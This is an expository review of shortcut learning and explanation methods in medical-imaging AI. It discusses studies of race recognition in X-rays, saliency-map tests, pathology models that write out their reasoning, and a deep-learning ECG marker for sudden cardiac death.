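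The knee study makes it harder to assume that the networks that predicted sex, smoking and blood pressure from retinal photographs were detecting something in the eye. A researcher who claims to have found a new biological sign should be able to show that the same method, on the same images, does not predict bean consumption equally well. A strong result should meet this standard easily. An AUC of 0.97 is far above what the knee networks achieved, but the later retinal model for high blood pressure, which was right in 61% of cases, is in the same range as they were.

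### Covering and filtering parts of the image

Researchers can also remove part of the information in an image and measure how accurate the model remains. If a lung-disease model still does well on chest X-rays with the lungs covered, it must be able to get its answer from something else. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study, ran this test on several kinds of medical image. The results gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. In photographs of the eye, which doctors use to detect glaucoma, accuracy under the different masks showed no sign of one. The glaucoma model could still be using a shortcut, because a shortcut can be in the same place as the disease, and covering that region removes both.

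A good score on a masked image can be legitimate. Lung disease can affect the heart and the chest wall, and the outline of a mask cut to fit a patient's lungs still shows how large they are. Masking therefore works best when the part of the image left visible could not plausibly be related to the disease.

Filtering removes one kind of detail from the whole image. Gradual changes in brightness make up an image's broad shapes, and rapid changes make up its edges and fine texture. A low-pass filter keeps the gradual changes, which leaves a blur. A high-pass filter keeps the rapid ones, so the result resembles a faint line drawing or, if the filter is severe, looks blank. If a network does well on only one of the two filtered versions, researchers learn roughly what its signal looks like.

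### Race recognition and the explanations that failed

Researchers have used nearly all of these methods to work out how networks recognise patients' race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, used three large collections of chest X-rays to train and test networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Networks tested on a collection they had not trained on had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98 for each group. Networks could also distinguish Black from White patients in chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the neck and hand.

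Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category rather than a biological one, and point out that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. Two people can report different races without any difference in their organs. Yet something in the images is associated with self-reported race, and the team tried to find it by testing possible explanations one after another.

In some of the tests, researchers tried to predict race from the suspected factor without the image. A low AUC in these tests means that the factor carries too little information to explain the result. In other tests, they removed the factor from the images or held it constant. A high AUC then means that networks can predict race without it.

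| Suspected source | Test | AUC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Body-mass index alone, no image | 0.55 |
| Body build | Images, within groups of similar body-mass index | 0.92–0.99 |
| Disease | Diagnoses alone, no image | 0.52–0.61 |
| Disease | Images of patients with no abnormal finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Disease | Network trained on a set with equal disease distribution | 0.75 |
| Breast density and age | These two alone, no image (mammograms gave 0.81) | 0.61 |
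| Bone density | Images with the brightest areas clipped | 0.95–0.96 (Black patients) |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | These factors alone, no image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Image quality | Images with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Image quality | Blurred images | 0.64–0.72 |

The combined test is the most informative. Even a network that could perfectly determine a patient's age, sex, build and diagnoses from an X-ray would be expected to reach only about 0.65 from those factors, while the networks that used the images exceeded 0.95. The bone test is weaker because the team could not check whether some bone remained visible after the clipping. The 0.75 for equal disease distribution could mean that disease contributes more than the other tests suggest, or that balancing the diseases left fewer images to learn from.

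Filtering did not isolate the signal. Networks trained on blurred images kept much of their accuracy until the blurring was severe, and networks trained on fine texture did well on images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at resolutions of 160 by 160 pixels or higher, and was still better than chance at 4 by 4. One-ninth of an image usually worked almost as well as the whole. When the researchers covered the regions that heat maps had marked as important, accuracy fell, but the AUC remained at 0.67 or above.

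So the information is spread through the whole image, and much of it is redundant. This redundancy also limits the filtering experiments, which show where racial information is available but not necessarily where the original network found it. The team trained new networks on the altered images, and a network trained only on fine texture may learn a cue that a network trained on the full image did not use.

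Gichoya and colleagues argue that the networks do not depend on local differences in how hospitals take images, because accuracy held up across collections and when they trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment. They add that in two of the collections, staff took all the images in the same locations by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". But Zech and colleagues had found that a network could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error in 6,254 test images. If the racial mix of patients differs between departments, a network could use the department to help predict race even within one hospital.

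### Replies to the race study

In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) tried to repeat the result with ultrasound videos of the heart. They had 433,469 videos from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles and 99,909 from Stanford. Networks predicted age and sex well, but race only weakly. A network trained at Stanford had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71 for race when the team tested it at Cedars-Sinai.

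The team then tested race as Zech and colleagues had tested pneumonia, by creating training sets in which race was linked to sex to a chosen degree. The link ranged from none, with the same share of men among White and non-White patients, to complete, with every White patient a man and every non-White patient a woman. As the link became stronger, the network's AUC for race rose from close to chance towards 0.84, its AUC for sex, because it was detecting sex, which predicted race in those data. Linking race to age had a similar effect, with the AUC for race rising towards 0.85. When the researchers reversed the experiment and linked sex to race in the training data, the network's accuracy for sex hardly changed, which suggests that the videos contain little independent information about race.

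This shows that a confounder can produce apparent race recognition, but it is less clear that confounding by age or sex explains much of it in ordinary data. At Cedars-Sinai, where the share of men differed only slightly between White and Black patients, matching the groups by sex lowered the AUC from 0.59 to 0.57. Models recognize race far more accurately from chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues got an AUC of only 0.65 from age, sex, disease and build together, so a confounder that accounts for the rest would have to be something else. Duffy and colleagues say they cannot extend their findings to other types of image.

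In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter proposed that part of the signal comes from the technical conditions under which staff take and process an X-ray, such as the direction in which the beam passes through the chest. Lotter reports that these parameters affect how well a model recognises race, and that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of disease models to wrongly label ill patients healthy more often in some groups than in others. The explanation fits several of the earlier results. Exposure and processing affect the whole picture, so their traces could survive cropping and many filters, and hospitals in different cities may share the imaging habits that link these parameters to race. But the parameters may not fully explain how models recognise race.

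Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, removed the anatomy by reducing each X-ray to the number of pixels at each level of grey, and could still predict race to some extent. A difference in exposure would change those counts, but so would a difference in the tissue that the beam passed through, so either could explain the result.

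A more recent study, *RadDiff* (2026), argues for a technical explanation. It describes a program that compares two sets of X-rays and puts the differences into words. After applying it to X-rays of White and Asian patients, the researchers conclude that race recognition is "largely driven by non-biological confounders". Their method does not support so strong a conclusion. A difference between two sets of images is a candidate for what the network uses, but someone would still have to remove that difference and show that recognition drops sharply. The program also has to describe the difference in words, which may be impossible for a signal that survives in images no radiologist can recognise.

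The source of the signal is therefore still disputed. Acquisition settings probably account for some of it, but nobody has shown how much. All of these teams worked with existing images. A more decisive experiment would be to X-ray people from every group on the same machine, in the same position and at the same exposure, and then test whether the networks could still tell the groups apart. Duffy and colleagues want the mechanism settled because, until it is known, people may take the result as evidence that races are biologically distinct, a belief that has already led to several mistakes in medicine.

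### Whether a disease model uses what it has encoded

A model trained to find disease may also detect a patient's race and use it in a way that affects the diagnosis. Many products could have this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 AI-enabled devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*.

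Gichoya and colleagues took a trained disease model, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. The new layer could do so, and they concluded that disease models are at risk of relying on racial information. Glocker and colleagues object that the test shows only that the information is present in the frozen layers, because the original last layer has its own weights and may ignore it.

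Suppose a network produces two features, *a* and *b*, and calculates disease risk from *a* + *b*, while race is associated with *a* − *b*. A new last layer could predict race very well from the same features. But if *a* and *b* vary independently and by the same amount, their sum and difference are uncorrelated, and the disease score would not depend on race. If race were associated with *a* + *b* instead, the disease score would vary with race. The test that Gichoya and colleagues used would be positive in both cases.

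Glocker and colleagues examined earlier findings that disease models made different kinds of error for different racial groups. In one of the X-ray collections, the Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than the others, and the groups differed in how often they had each disease. When the team drew new test sets that evened out these differences, part of the disparity in errors disappeared. The rest may reflect a shortcut or another difference that they had not corrected.

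*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* trains one model to predict both a disease and a trait such as age, which makes it possible to vary how strongly the model encodes the trait. If the model's unfairness rises and falls with the encoding, a shortcut is a likely cause. In some of the clinical tasks, the unfairness did not follow the encoding, so it must have had another source.

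Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, designed an audit that can detect a model's reliance on cues people cannot see. To check whether a disease model relies on a patient's sex, an auditor needs two further models, one trained on the disease with men and women balanced and one trained only to predict sex. The auditor divides the images into regions and uses heat maps to rank the regions by their importance to each model. The rankings of the two disease models are then compared with that of the sex model. If the audited model's ranking is more similar to it than the balanced model's is, the audited model is probably using sex. Achara and colleagues found that the similarity between the audited model and the sex model grew as they strengthened the link between sex and disease in the training data, for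 both chest X-rays and brain scans. However, this evidence is a correlation, and it depends on heat maps that may be unreliable.

### An audit of an image-and-text model

Many newer systems start from a large model that other developers have already trained on images together with medical text. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on software for finding shortcuts, warns that a shortcut in such a model can spread to every tool built on it. In August 2026, Pedersen and colleagues published their audit of one of these models, MedCLIP. An earlier study had found that six image-and-text models, including MedCLIP, performed better on chest X-rays with drains than on those without.

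Pedersen and colleagues froze MedCLIP's image network and attached 17 small classifiers, called probes, at successive depths. Each probe predicts whether the disease is present from what the network has computed up to that point. Other researchers had earlier experimented with planted shortcuts and found that a small mark, such as a red square, made probes more confident in the late layers, while noise spread over the whole image made them more confident in the early layers. Pedersen's team looked for the same patterns with real drains and scanners.

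For collapsed lungs, confidence stayed low until the thirteenth of the network's 16 blocks and then jumped. Among patients without a collapsed lung, it was higher for those with a drain. The researchers interpret this as a sign of a shortcut, but the evidence is thin. They measured confidence as the score's distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that confidently and correctly ruled out a collapsed lung would look the same as one misled by the drain. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than in the older network. Their comparison of two makes of scanner was even less conclusive, because one make had produced only four of the test images showing a collapsed lung.

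Their inspection of the data may matter more than the probes. A program had labelled images of healthy lungs by whether there was a drain next to the lung. The team checked five of these images by eye and found a drain in three that the program had labelled as having none. In another collection, one "chest X-ray" showed a skull but had labels for lung disease. An audit that sorts images by whether they show a drain depends on accurate labels, and some of the people most interested in shortcuts have had to work with poor ones.

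### Shortcuts that nobody thought to test for

Most of these methods, including matching, splitting the test set and comparing a model with a sex predictor, require someone to name the suspected factor and record it for every patient. Most of the remedies do too. Müller and Berens compared several ways of training a network to avoid a shortcut and got the best results by combining two that both require a label for the confounder. One shows the network rare combinations of disease and confounder more often, and the other forces it to keep information about disease and confounder in separate parts of its internal representation.

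If a model passes a test for hospital, age and sex, the auditors have good evidence that it doesn't depend heavily on those factors, but they have learned little about any they didn't list. Zech and colleagues worked out only afterwards why their network could separate Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients so perfectly. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital had stored one department's images with the colours inverted. The difference was obvious once someone looked through the images, but no one had thought to test for it. Removing a known shortcut doesn't ensure that a model stops using shortcuts either. When the Dartmouth team blocked one of the cues in the knee X-rays, the network learned another that it had not used before.

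The problem is worst for signals that experts do not recognise. Doctors have no expectations about a texture in the pancreas that no one had measured before, so they cannot easily tell which results would be absurd.

External validation is the main exception, because it can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified. If a model stays accurate at twenty hospitals with different scanners, patients and routines, that result rules out many shortcuts at once, though not those that come from practices the hospitals share.

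The researchers who found the asthma rule in the 1990s had a neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than the simpler models they compared it with. They could have corrected the network for asthma, but they decided against using it on patients because they had found the problem only by reading a different model and could not tell what else the network had learned.

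## Tests of whether explanations show what a model uses

The researchers who gave up on their pneumonia network in the 1990s could not find out why it had given a patient a particular score. Many newer models come with a post-hoc explanation, usually a heat map and sometimes a rationale in words. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what determined the output, and plausible if an expert finds it convincing. If a model uses a shortcut, a faithful heat map would look wrong to a radiologist.

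### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Many heat maps in medical papers come from a method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). It works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly one pattern appears at each place. The patterns become more complex in later layers, but even the last convolutional layer preserves their rough positions. In two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, that layer's feature maps had 14 by 14 cells.

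To explain a score y for pneumonia, say, the software takes the feature maps from this layer and calculates the gradient of y for every cell. The gradient is the rate at which the score would rise if the number in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all Z cells of a feature map A gives that map's weight:

weight of A = (1/Z) × (sum over all cells of ∂y/∂A)

The software then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results together cell by cell, and replaces any negative total with zero:

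heat in a cell = max(0, sum over all maps of weight × value in that cell)

Finally, the software stretches the grid to the size of the scan and colours it. Suppose a network has only two feature maps. The first has a weight of 2 and a value of 3 in a cell over the left lung. The second has a weight of −1 and a value of 4 in a cell over the right lung. All other values are zero. The left cell gets a heat of 6. The right cell's total is −4, which the software sets to zero, so the right lung looks blank even though the pattern there lowered the score.

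At best, the map shows roughly where the network found patterns that raised the score, but not what they were or why they mattered. On a chest X-ray 35 centimetres wide, one cell of a 14-by-14 grid covers a 2.5-centimetre square, which could contain a small tumour, the edge of a rib and part of a drain. Selvaraju and colleagues concede that their map of a cat photograph doesn't make clear why the network chose the label "tiger cat". To show finer detail such as the cat's stripes, they multiplied the map by the output of another method, Guided Backpropagation, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

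### Whether a map depends on the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps change when the network does. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, making new maps at each stage. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even after the network had lost everything it had learned. Selvaraju and colleagues had added Guided Backpropagation to Grad-CAM to give finer detail, and this addition failed the test.

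In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. Yet the map produced by Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and someone who saw only the map could have mistaken it for a sensible explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces the outlines in a picture and needs no training.

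Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests, so the results don't discredit heat maps in general. But passing shows only that a map depends on what the network learned. Such a map can still give a doctor no useful information about the patient.

### Comparisons with radiologists' markings

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps with radiologists' judgement. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays to provide the ground truth, and three others marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark. The team tested seven heat-map methods by how much the highlighted area overlapped the outline and by hit rate, the share of findings for which the hottest point fell inside the outline.

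Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap with the ground truth was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. For lung lesions, the hit rate was 65.9% lower. But for two findings, one of them the filling of air spaces in the lung, the maps overlapped the ground truth better than the radiologists' markings did.

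Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether a poor result comes from the map or the model. Their network detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the map's hottest point was on the device in only 35.7% of cases. The map may have been inaccurate, or the network may have recognised these patients partly from something else in the image. In the second case, the map could have been accurate and the radiologists' outline the wrong comparison.

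*MedicalPatchNet* (2025) later used the same markings to evaluate a model designed to explain itself, and *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) used them to test whether language models that accept images can locate findings. Such comparisons measure agreement with experts. They cannot be used for an unrecognised signal, because radiologists cannot outline a pattern they do not see.

### Heat maps as warnings of error

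A doctor with a flagged scan mainly needs to know whether that flag is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heat maps could help with this. They trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH and collected 303,768 yes-or-no decisions from each across the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site, so a reliable warning would have been useful.

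For each decision, the team measured how concentrated the heat was on the chest. They divided the share of the heat inside the chest region by the share of the picture that the region covered. If the chest fills half the picture and contains 80% of the heat, the result is 1.6, and evenly spread heat gives 1. They then calculated an AUC for telling correct flags from wrong ones, and compared it with the AUC for the network's own confidence, measured by how far its score was above the threshold. These are the results for the convolutional network:

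| Where the X-rays came from | AUC using the heat map | AUC using the network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, where it was trained | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The map was no better than chance at the two American sites. It was somewhat informative in Hanoi, but much of this came from differences between diseases, since some diseases produce both more concentrated maps and fewer errors. Among flags for the same disease, the map was better than chance in only 3 of 20 comparisons.

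Combining the two measures did not help either. Among flags with similar confidence, the more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong at the NIH but more often right in Hanoi. A rule fitted at the NIH therefore treated concentrated maps in Hanoi as a sign of error, and the AUC there fell by 0.023. The team could rule out an AUC gain of more than 0.011 for both networks at every site.

The measure is crude because it counts heat on the wrong part of the lung as heat on the chest. A radiologist looking at the map might notice errors that the measure misses. Some of the NIH "errors" may also be mistakes in the labels, which a program extracted from radiologists' reports. But a panel of radiologists provided the labels at Stanford, and the heat map was no better there.

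Developers often evaluate their maps in a way that could not reveal this problem. *PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians gave 100 heat maps an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, and that 93% of the maps focused wholly or partly on the lungs or chest. All 100 came from images the model had classified correctly. A doctor cannot use plausibility to decide which answers to trust if maps for wrong answers look just as good, as they mostly did by one measure in the study by Chapagai and colleagues.

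### Explanations that can turn out to be false

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Explainable to Explained AI* that a heat map is only a measurement. They define an explanation as a description in words of what the model does that must also predict the model's output on new images. Suppose the explanation is that a network tells cows from camels by whether the background is meadow or desert. It predicts that the network will mistake a cow in a desert for a camel, which anyone can test with a photograph.

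The team tested an explanation drawn from an earlier study of a model that estimates risk from microscope slides of bowel cancer. The explanation was that orderly glands and immune cells lower the score, while tumour cells mixed with fat raise it. The researchers moved a small window across a slide to bring one of these features gradually into view, and recorded the score at each step. The score rose consistently as fat appeared among the tumour cells, which pathologists now recognise as a warning sign. But it also rose when healthy glands appeared, and in one example it rose with immune cells, although many other regions with immune cells had low scores. Two of the three claims were therefore wrong or incomplete. Moving the window also pushes other tissue out of view, so a change in score may not be due only to the feature that appeared.

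Schirris and colleagues then tried to measure how good an explanation is. They had GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, describe a patch of tissue and use the explanation to predict whether the risk model had scored the patch high or low. On 132 patches, predictions using the detailed explanation had an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. A much simpler explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, also reached 0.62, and a deliberately irrelevant one about cows and camels reached 0.55. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the detailed explanation reached 0.79 and the simple one 0.77. GPT-4o can misread tissue, which may explain some of the failures. Even so, an explanation that sounded well informed predicted the risk model's scores only slightly better than chance on ordinary patches.

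### What attention leaves out

Models that analyze microscope slides usually divide the image into thousands of tiles. An attention mechanism gives each tile a weight, which determines how much the tile contributes to the summary the model uses to calculate its score. Researchers often display these weights as a heat map. But the map doesn't show whether a tile raised or lowered the score, so two heavily weighted tiles with opposite effects can look the same.

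Grisi, Faryna and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from routine histology improves risk stratification for biochemical recurrence*, tested how individual image tiles affected the output of a model that predicts whether prostate cancer will return after surgery. They removed tiles from the input one at a time and recalculated the risk. If the risk fell without a tile, that tile had been raising it. For each patient in one test group, they took the ten tiles that raised the risk most and the ten that lowered it most, then grouped the tiles by similarity in the model's internal representation. A pathologist can examine the tiles in a group and try to name what they share, so this grouping is one way to look for interpretable features inside a network.

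A pathologist found known signs of aggressive cancer in many of the risk-raising groups, but another risk-raising group contained little or no cancer and was mostly the muscular and fibrous tissue that supports the prostate. Grisi and colleagues suggest that the model picked up a sign that current risk scores leave out. This is a good candidate for an unrecognised signal, but the evidence is one pathologist's reading of slides from the hospital that supplied the training data. Grisi and colleagues call for blinded review by several experts.

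Removing single tiles is an experiment, so it is better evidence of what a model uses than attention is, but it can miss a signal that many tiles share. If the signal is as redundant as race is in chest X-rays, removing one part might hardly change the result, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that the part contained nothing important.

Pathologists' preferences are a weaker test. In *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues asked eight pathologists to rank three kinds of map by biological relevance in 25 cases. The team's own method, CytoMap, which highlights areas about the size of a cell, came first in 86% of the senior pathologists' rankings and 97% of the junior pathologists'. These rankings show that pathologists prefer the maps, but not that the model used the areas they highlight. In 15% of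 the errors the team reviewed, the map highlighted the right tissue and the model still gave the wrong answer.

### Reasons in words

Some newer medical models write out their reasons. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025), Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring give the example of a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money, but is really worried about his own role. He would still reject it if money became available. Researchers can test a model's stated reasons in the same way, by changing what it cites. If a model diagnoses heart failure and cites an enlarged heart, they can edit the image to make the heart a normal size and see whether the diagnosis changes. They can also add a cue to the patient's record, such as another doctor's guess, and check whether the model adopts it without mentioning it in the rationale. Doctors' grades of the rationale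 cannot replace these experiments, because a medically correct reason may have played no part in the answer.

The way developers train models to explain their readings of slides gives some reason to doubt the explanations. *CPathAgent* (2025) gave images and fragments of the matching pathology reports to another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote out steps of visual reasoning for the training data. Gemini therefore had part of a pathologist's findings before it wrote the steps that were supposed to lead to them. A model trained on this material learns to imitate a pathologist's reasoning. It may also learn to base its answers on the features it describes, but fluent explanations are not evidence that it does.

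### A model that searches slides as pathologists do

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology-CoT*, used software to record how eight pathologists moved around and zoomed in on 137 slides of lymph nodes from patients with bowel cancer, and kept the regions where the pathologists lingered. Because these logs show where a pathologist looked but not why, an AI model drafted a reason for each region. Two pathologists from other hospitals then accepted, edited or rejected the drafts, and left more than 80% of the text unchanged. The reasons are largely a model's guesses about what one pathologist was thinking, which another pathologist approved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the drafts may have influenced the reviewers.

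The resulting system, Pathology-o3, first uses a small detector trained on the logs to select regions of a new slide. Gemini 2.5 Pro then describes an enlarged picture of each region and combines the descriptions into a diagnosis. The team published its results in July 2026. According to Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists may be better*, the system flagged every cancerous slide in the first test, and 15.5% of its flags were wrong. On slides from another source, it flagged 97.6% of the cancerous ones, and 37.1% of its flags were wrong. The 2025 preprint also gives an accuracy of 75.4% for the first test, but this cannot describe the same decisions, because a test that misses no cancers and has 15.5% of its flags wrong must be right at least 84.5% of the time.

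Because the system imitates the pathologists' search, a pathologist can partly check its grounds by looking at a selected region to see whether it contains cancer cells. The second model sees only the enlarged regions and a small overview of the slide, so fine detail elsewhere cannot have influenced its reading, a guarantee that an ordinary heat map does not give.

But the detector gives no reason for choosing a region, and nobody can see which features of the region led to the diagnosis. When Wang and colleagues kept the detector and replaced Gemini with other models, the share of correct flags ranged from 43% to 56%, compared with 84% for Gemini. The choice of regions therefore only partly determines the answer. Shuffling the order of the regions made little difference, while limiting their number made the system miss more cancers. This is evidence that the diagnosis depends on the regions,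 but not that it depends on the features named in the written reasons.

The approach also suits tasks that pathologists already know how to do. A detector trained to imitate them will tend to skip tissue they consider uninformative. Grisi and colleagues deliberately kept all the tissue on their slides, including the benign parts. A model limited to the areas where pathologists look for cancer might have excluded the supporting tissue that raised the risk their model predicted.

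### The dispute over post-hoc explanations

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations of this sort offer false hope to a doctor deciding about a single patient. Hatherley and colleagues defend more modest uses and reply to the critics' main objections. One is that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model, so it matches the model's real workings by chance, if at all. Another, from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is that a heat map shows only which parts of an image a network focuses on. A third is that even a perfect account of how a model reached its answer would not show that a doctor should accept that answer.

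The first objection is too sweeping. Chapagai and colleagues tested a convolutional network that averages each final feature map and adds up the weighted averages to get the score. They point out that in such networks the underlying map is an exact rearrangement of the score, showing how much each part of the grid contributed. The map is therefore faithful in one sense, but it still failed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a rearranged score is not independent evidence of whether the score is correct. The other two objections fit the test results better.

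Hatherley and colleagues reply that doctors' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, yet people rely on them. That comparison works best when the explanation refers to something visible. If a radiologist points to a shadow on the lung, a colleague can check the shadow, however the radiologist came to notice it, but a heat map over a pancreas that looks normal gives the colleague nothing to check.

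They also suggest combining explanations with information about how developers built and tested the system. That could justify relying on the system, but most of the justification would come from the test results. Their claim that explanations sometimes help doctors make better decisions depends on experiments with users. Finally, they argue that an explanation can be literally false and still help a doctor predict how a model's output would change if the patient's data changed. This is a reasonable standard, and Schirris and colleagues have shown how to measure it, although their best explanation did poorly on ordinary patches.

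Heat maps are more useful to developers than to doctors, because developers can study many of them at once. If the maps for hundreds of X-rays highlight the metal token in the corner, a developer can crop out the token and measure whether the model's accuracy falls. A doctor with one patient usually has no time or means to run such an experiment. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the leaders of the 2022 comparison with radiologists, said in Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* that heat maps were "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

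## Studies that made the machine's signal visible to people

A heat map can show which part of a heart tracing affected a network's score, but not how changing the tracing would change the score. Some researchers have tried to turn the score into a feature that people can describe and measure without the model. The researchers can then test whether people can find the feature and whether it predicts the outcome by itself.

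### A marker of sudden cardiac death

The most thorough attempt to make the signal visible is *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature in June. An implanted defibrillator can stop many of the rhythm disturbances that cause these deaths, if doctors know who needs one. They decide mostly by the left ventricular ejection fraction (LVEF), the share of its blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Obermeyer told Scientific American that many people who die suddenly had a normal LVEF or had never had it measured, while most defibrillators implanted because of a low LVEF never fire.

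The team linked 441,614 ECGs from a Swedish region to death certificates and trained a 64-layer residual network, a standard design. Sudden death followed only about 1 in 200 ECGs within a year, so the researchers trained the network on several related tasks to help it learn more from the data. *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure about the study, describes three: predicting sudden cardiac death in everyone, separating it from other deaths among patients who died within a year, and predicting a low LVEF in patients who had had the ultrasound. The second task discourages a network from relying only on signs of age or frailty, which are common to many kinds of death.

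Nature published the referees' reports and the team's replies as a *Peer Review File*, which also shows how the researchers guarded against fooling themselves. They built the model on 30% of the patients, checked it on another 30% and left the remaining 40% untouched. They told the editor that if the paper went forward, they would retrain the model on the 60% already used, freeze it, and report its results on the other 40%, whatever they were.

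Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) gives the final results, from a locked set of 119,541 ECGs belonging to 35,885 patients under 80. The AUC was 0.872, compared with 0.837 for the version the referees saw. The model put 2.2% of the sample in its high-risk group, and 7.0% of that group died suddenly within a year, compared with 4.6% of patients with a low LVEF. The model and low LVEF mostly picked out different people, since 86.1% of the model's high-risk group had no known low LVEF.

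At a rate of 7.0%, about 93 of every 100 flags were not followed by sudden death within the year. In the earlier version, the high-risk group accounted for only 20.4% of sudden deaths, slightly more than the 18.1% that occurred in patients with a low LVEF. The model is therefore useful for finding a small group at unusually high risk, but most people who die suddenly would not be in that group.

### How the second network redrew a heartbeat

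To find out what raised the score, the team used a method called generative morphing. It began with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together on heartbeats. The first network compresses each beat into a short list of numbers, called a code, and the second rebuilds the beat from the code. Training also arranges the codes so that a small change to a code produces a slightly different but still realistic beat.

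The researchers then took a real low-risk heartbeat and altered it in small steps. At each step, the autoencoder drew a beat from the current code and the original risk model scored it. The risk model also supplied the direction in which to change the code so that the score would rise. In its simplest form, the rule is:

new code = old code + step size × rate at which the risk score rises as the code changes

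Code & Cure describes several thousand such steps, which together make a video of a low-risk beat turning into a high-risk one. The autoencoder is needed because most ways of raising a network's score by adjusting voltages directly would produce a tracing that no heart could make.

Some of the changes were familiar. The overall direction of the heart's electrical activity shifted to the left, and the main spike grew less than it should from one chest lead to the next, a pattern that doctors associate with poor blood supply to the heart. The unfamiliar change was in lead aVL. The main wave in the low-risk beat rises, drops below the baseline and returns, while in the high-risk beat it comes down slowly and never goes below the baseline.

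Morphing shows which features raise the model's score, but it doesn't establish that those features cause death. The autoencoder has also learned which features tend to occur together in real hearts, so it may add a harmless feature because it usually accompanies a dangerous one. One of the referees suspected something similar.

### What the referees questioned

This referee pointed out that the altered wave in aVL often occurs with left anterior fascicular block, a known fault in the heart's conduction system that shifts the electrical axis to the left, and asked whether the slur added any information. The team replied with regressions that included the axis, heart rate, the standard intervals and a numerical measure of the slur. In the *Peer Review File*, they conclude that the slur adds independent information, about as much as the axis does.

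That is a fair summary of their table as a whole, but the results for aVL are mixed. The team measured how steeply the voltage changes and how abruptly that steepness changes. In aVL, steepness was clearly associated with sudden death after these adjustments. Patients whose tracing was one standard deviation less steep had a risk about 0.1 percentage points higher, against an average risk of 0.5%. Abruptness was not significantly associated with sudden death, though both measures were associated with dangerous rhythms.

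Another referee objected to the foreign data. The American records contained two dangerous heart rhythms, ventricular fibrillation and tachycardia, instead of sudden deaths, and the Taiwanese patients had come to an emergency department. The referee suggested moving these results to a supplement or dropping them. Obermeyer's team kept the results in the main text and added warnings, arguing that no single definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect and that a model is more believable if it predicts the outcome under several definitions. Patient Care Online reported that the AUC in the final paper was 0.822 in the United States and 0.767 in Taiwan.

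The referee also asked why the model predicted these rhythms better in the United States than in Sweden, where it had been trained. The authors gave two reasons. Americans' risks vary more, which makes high-risk patients easier to pick out, and American hospitals have a financial incentive to record dangerous rhythms. The much wider spread of the American risk scores supports the first explanation. The authors tried to check the second but found too few Swedish records of long-term heart monitoring.

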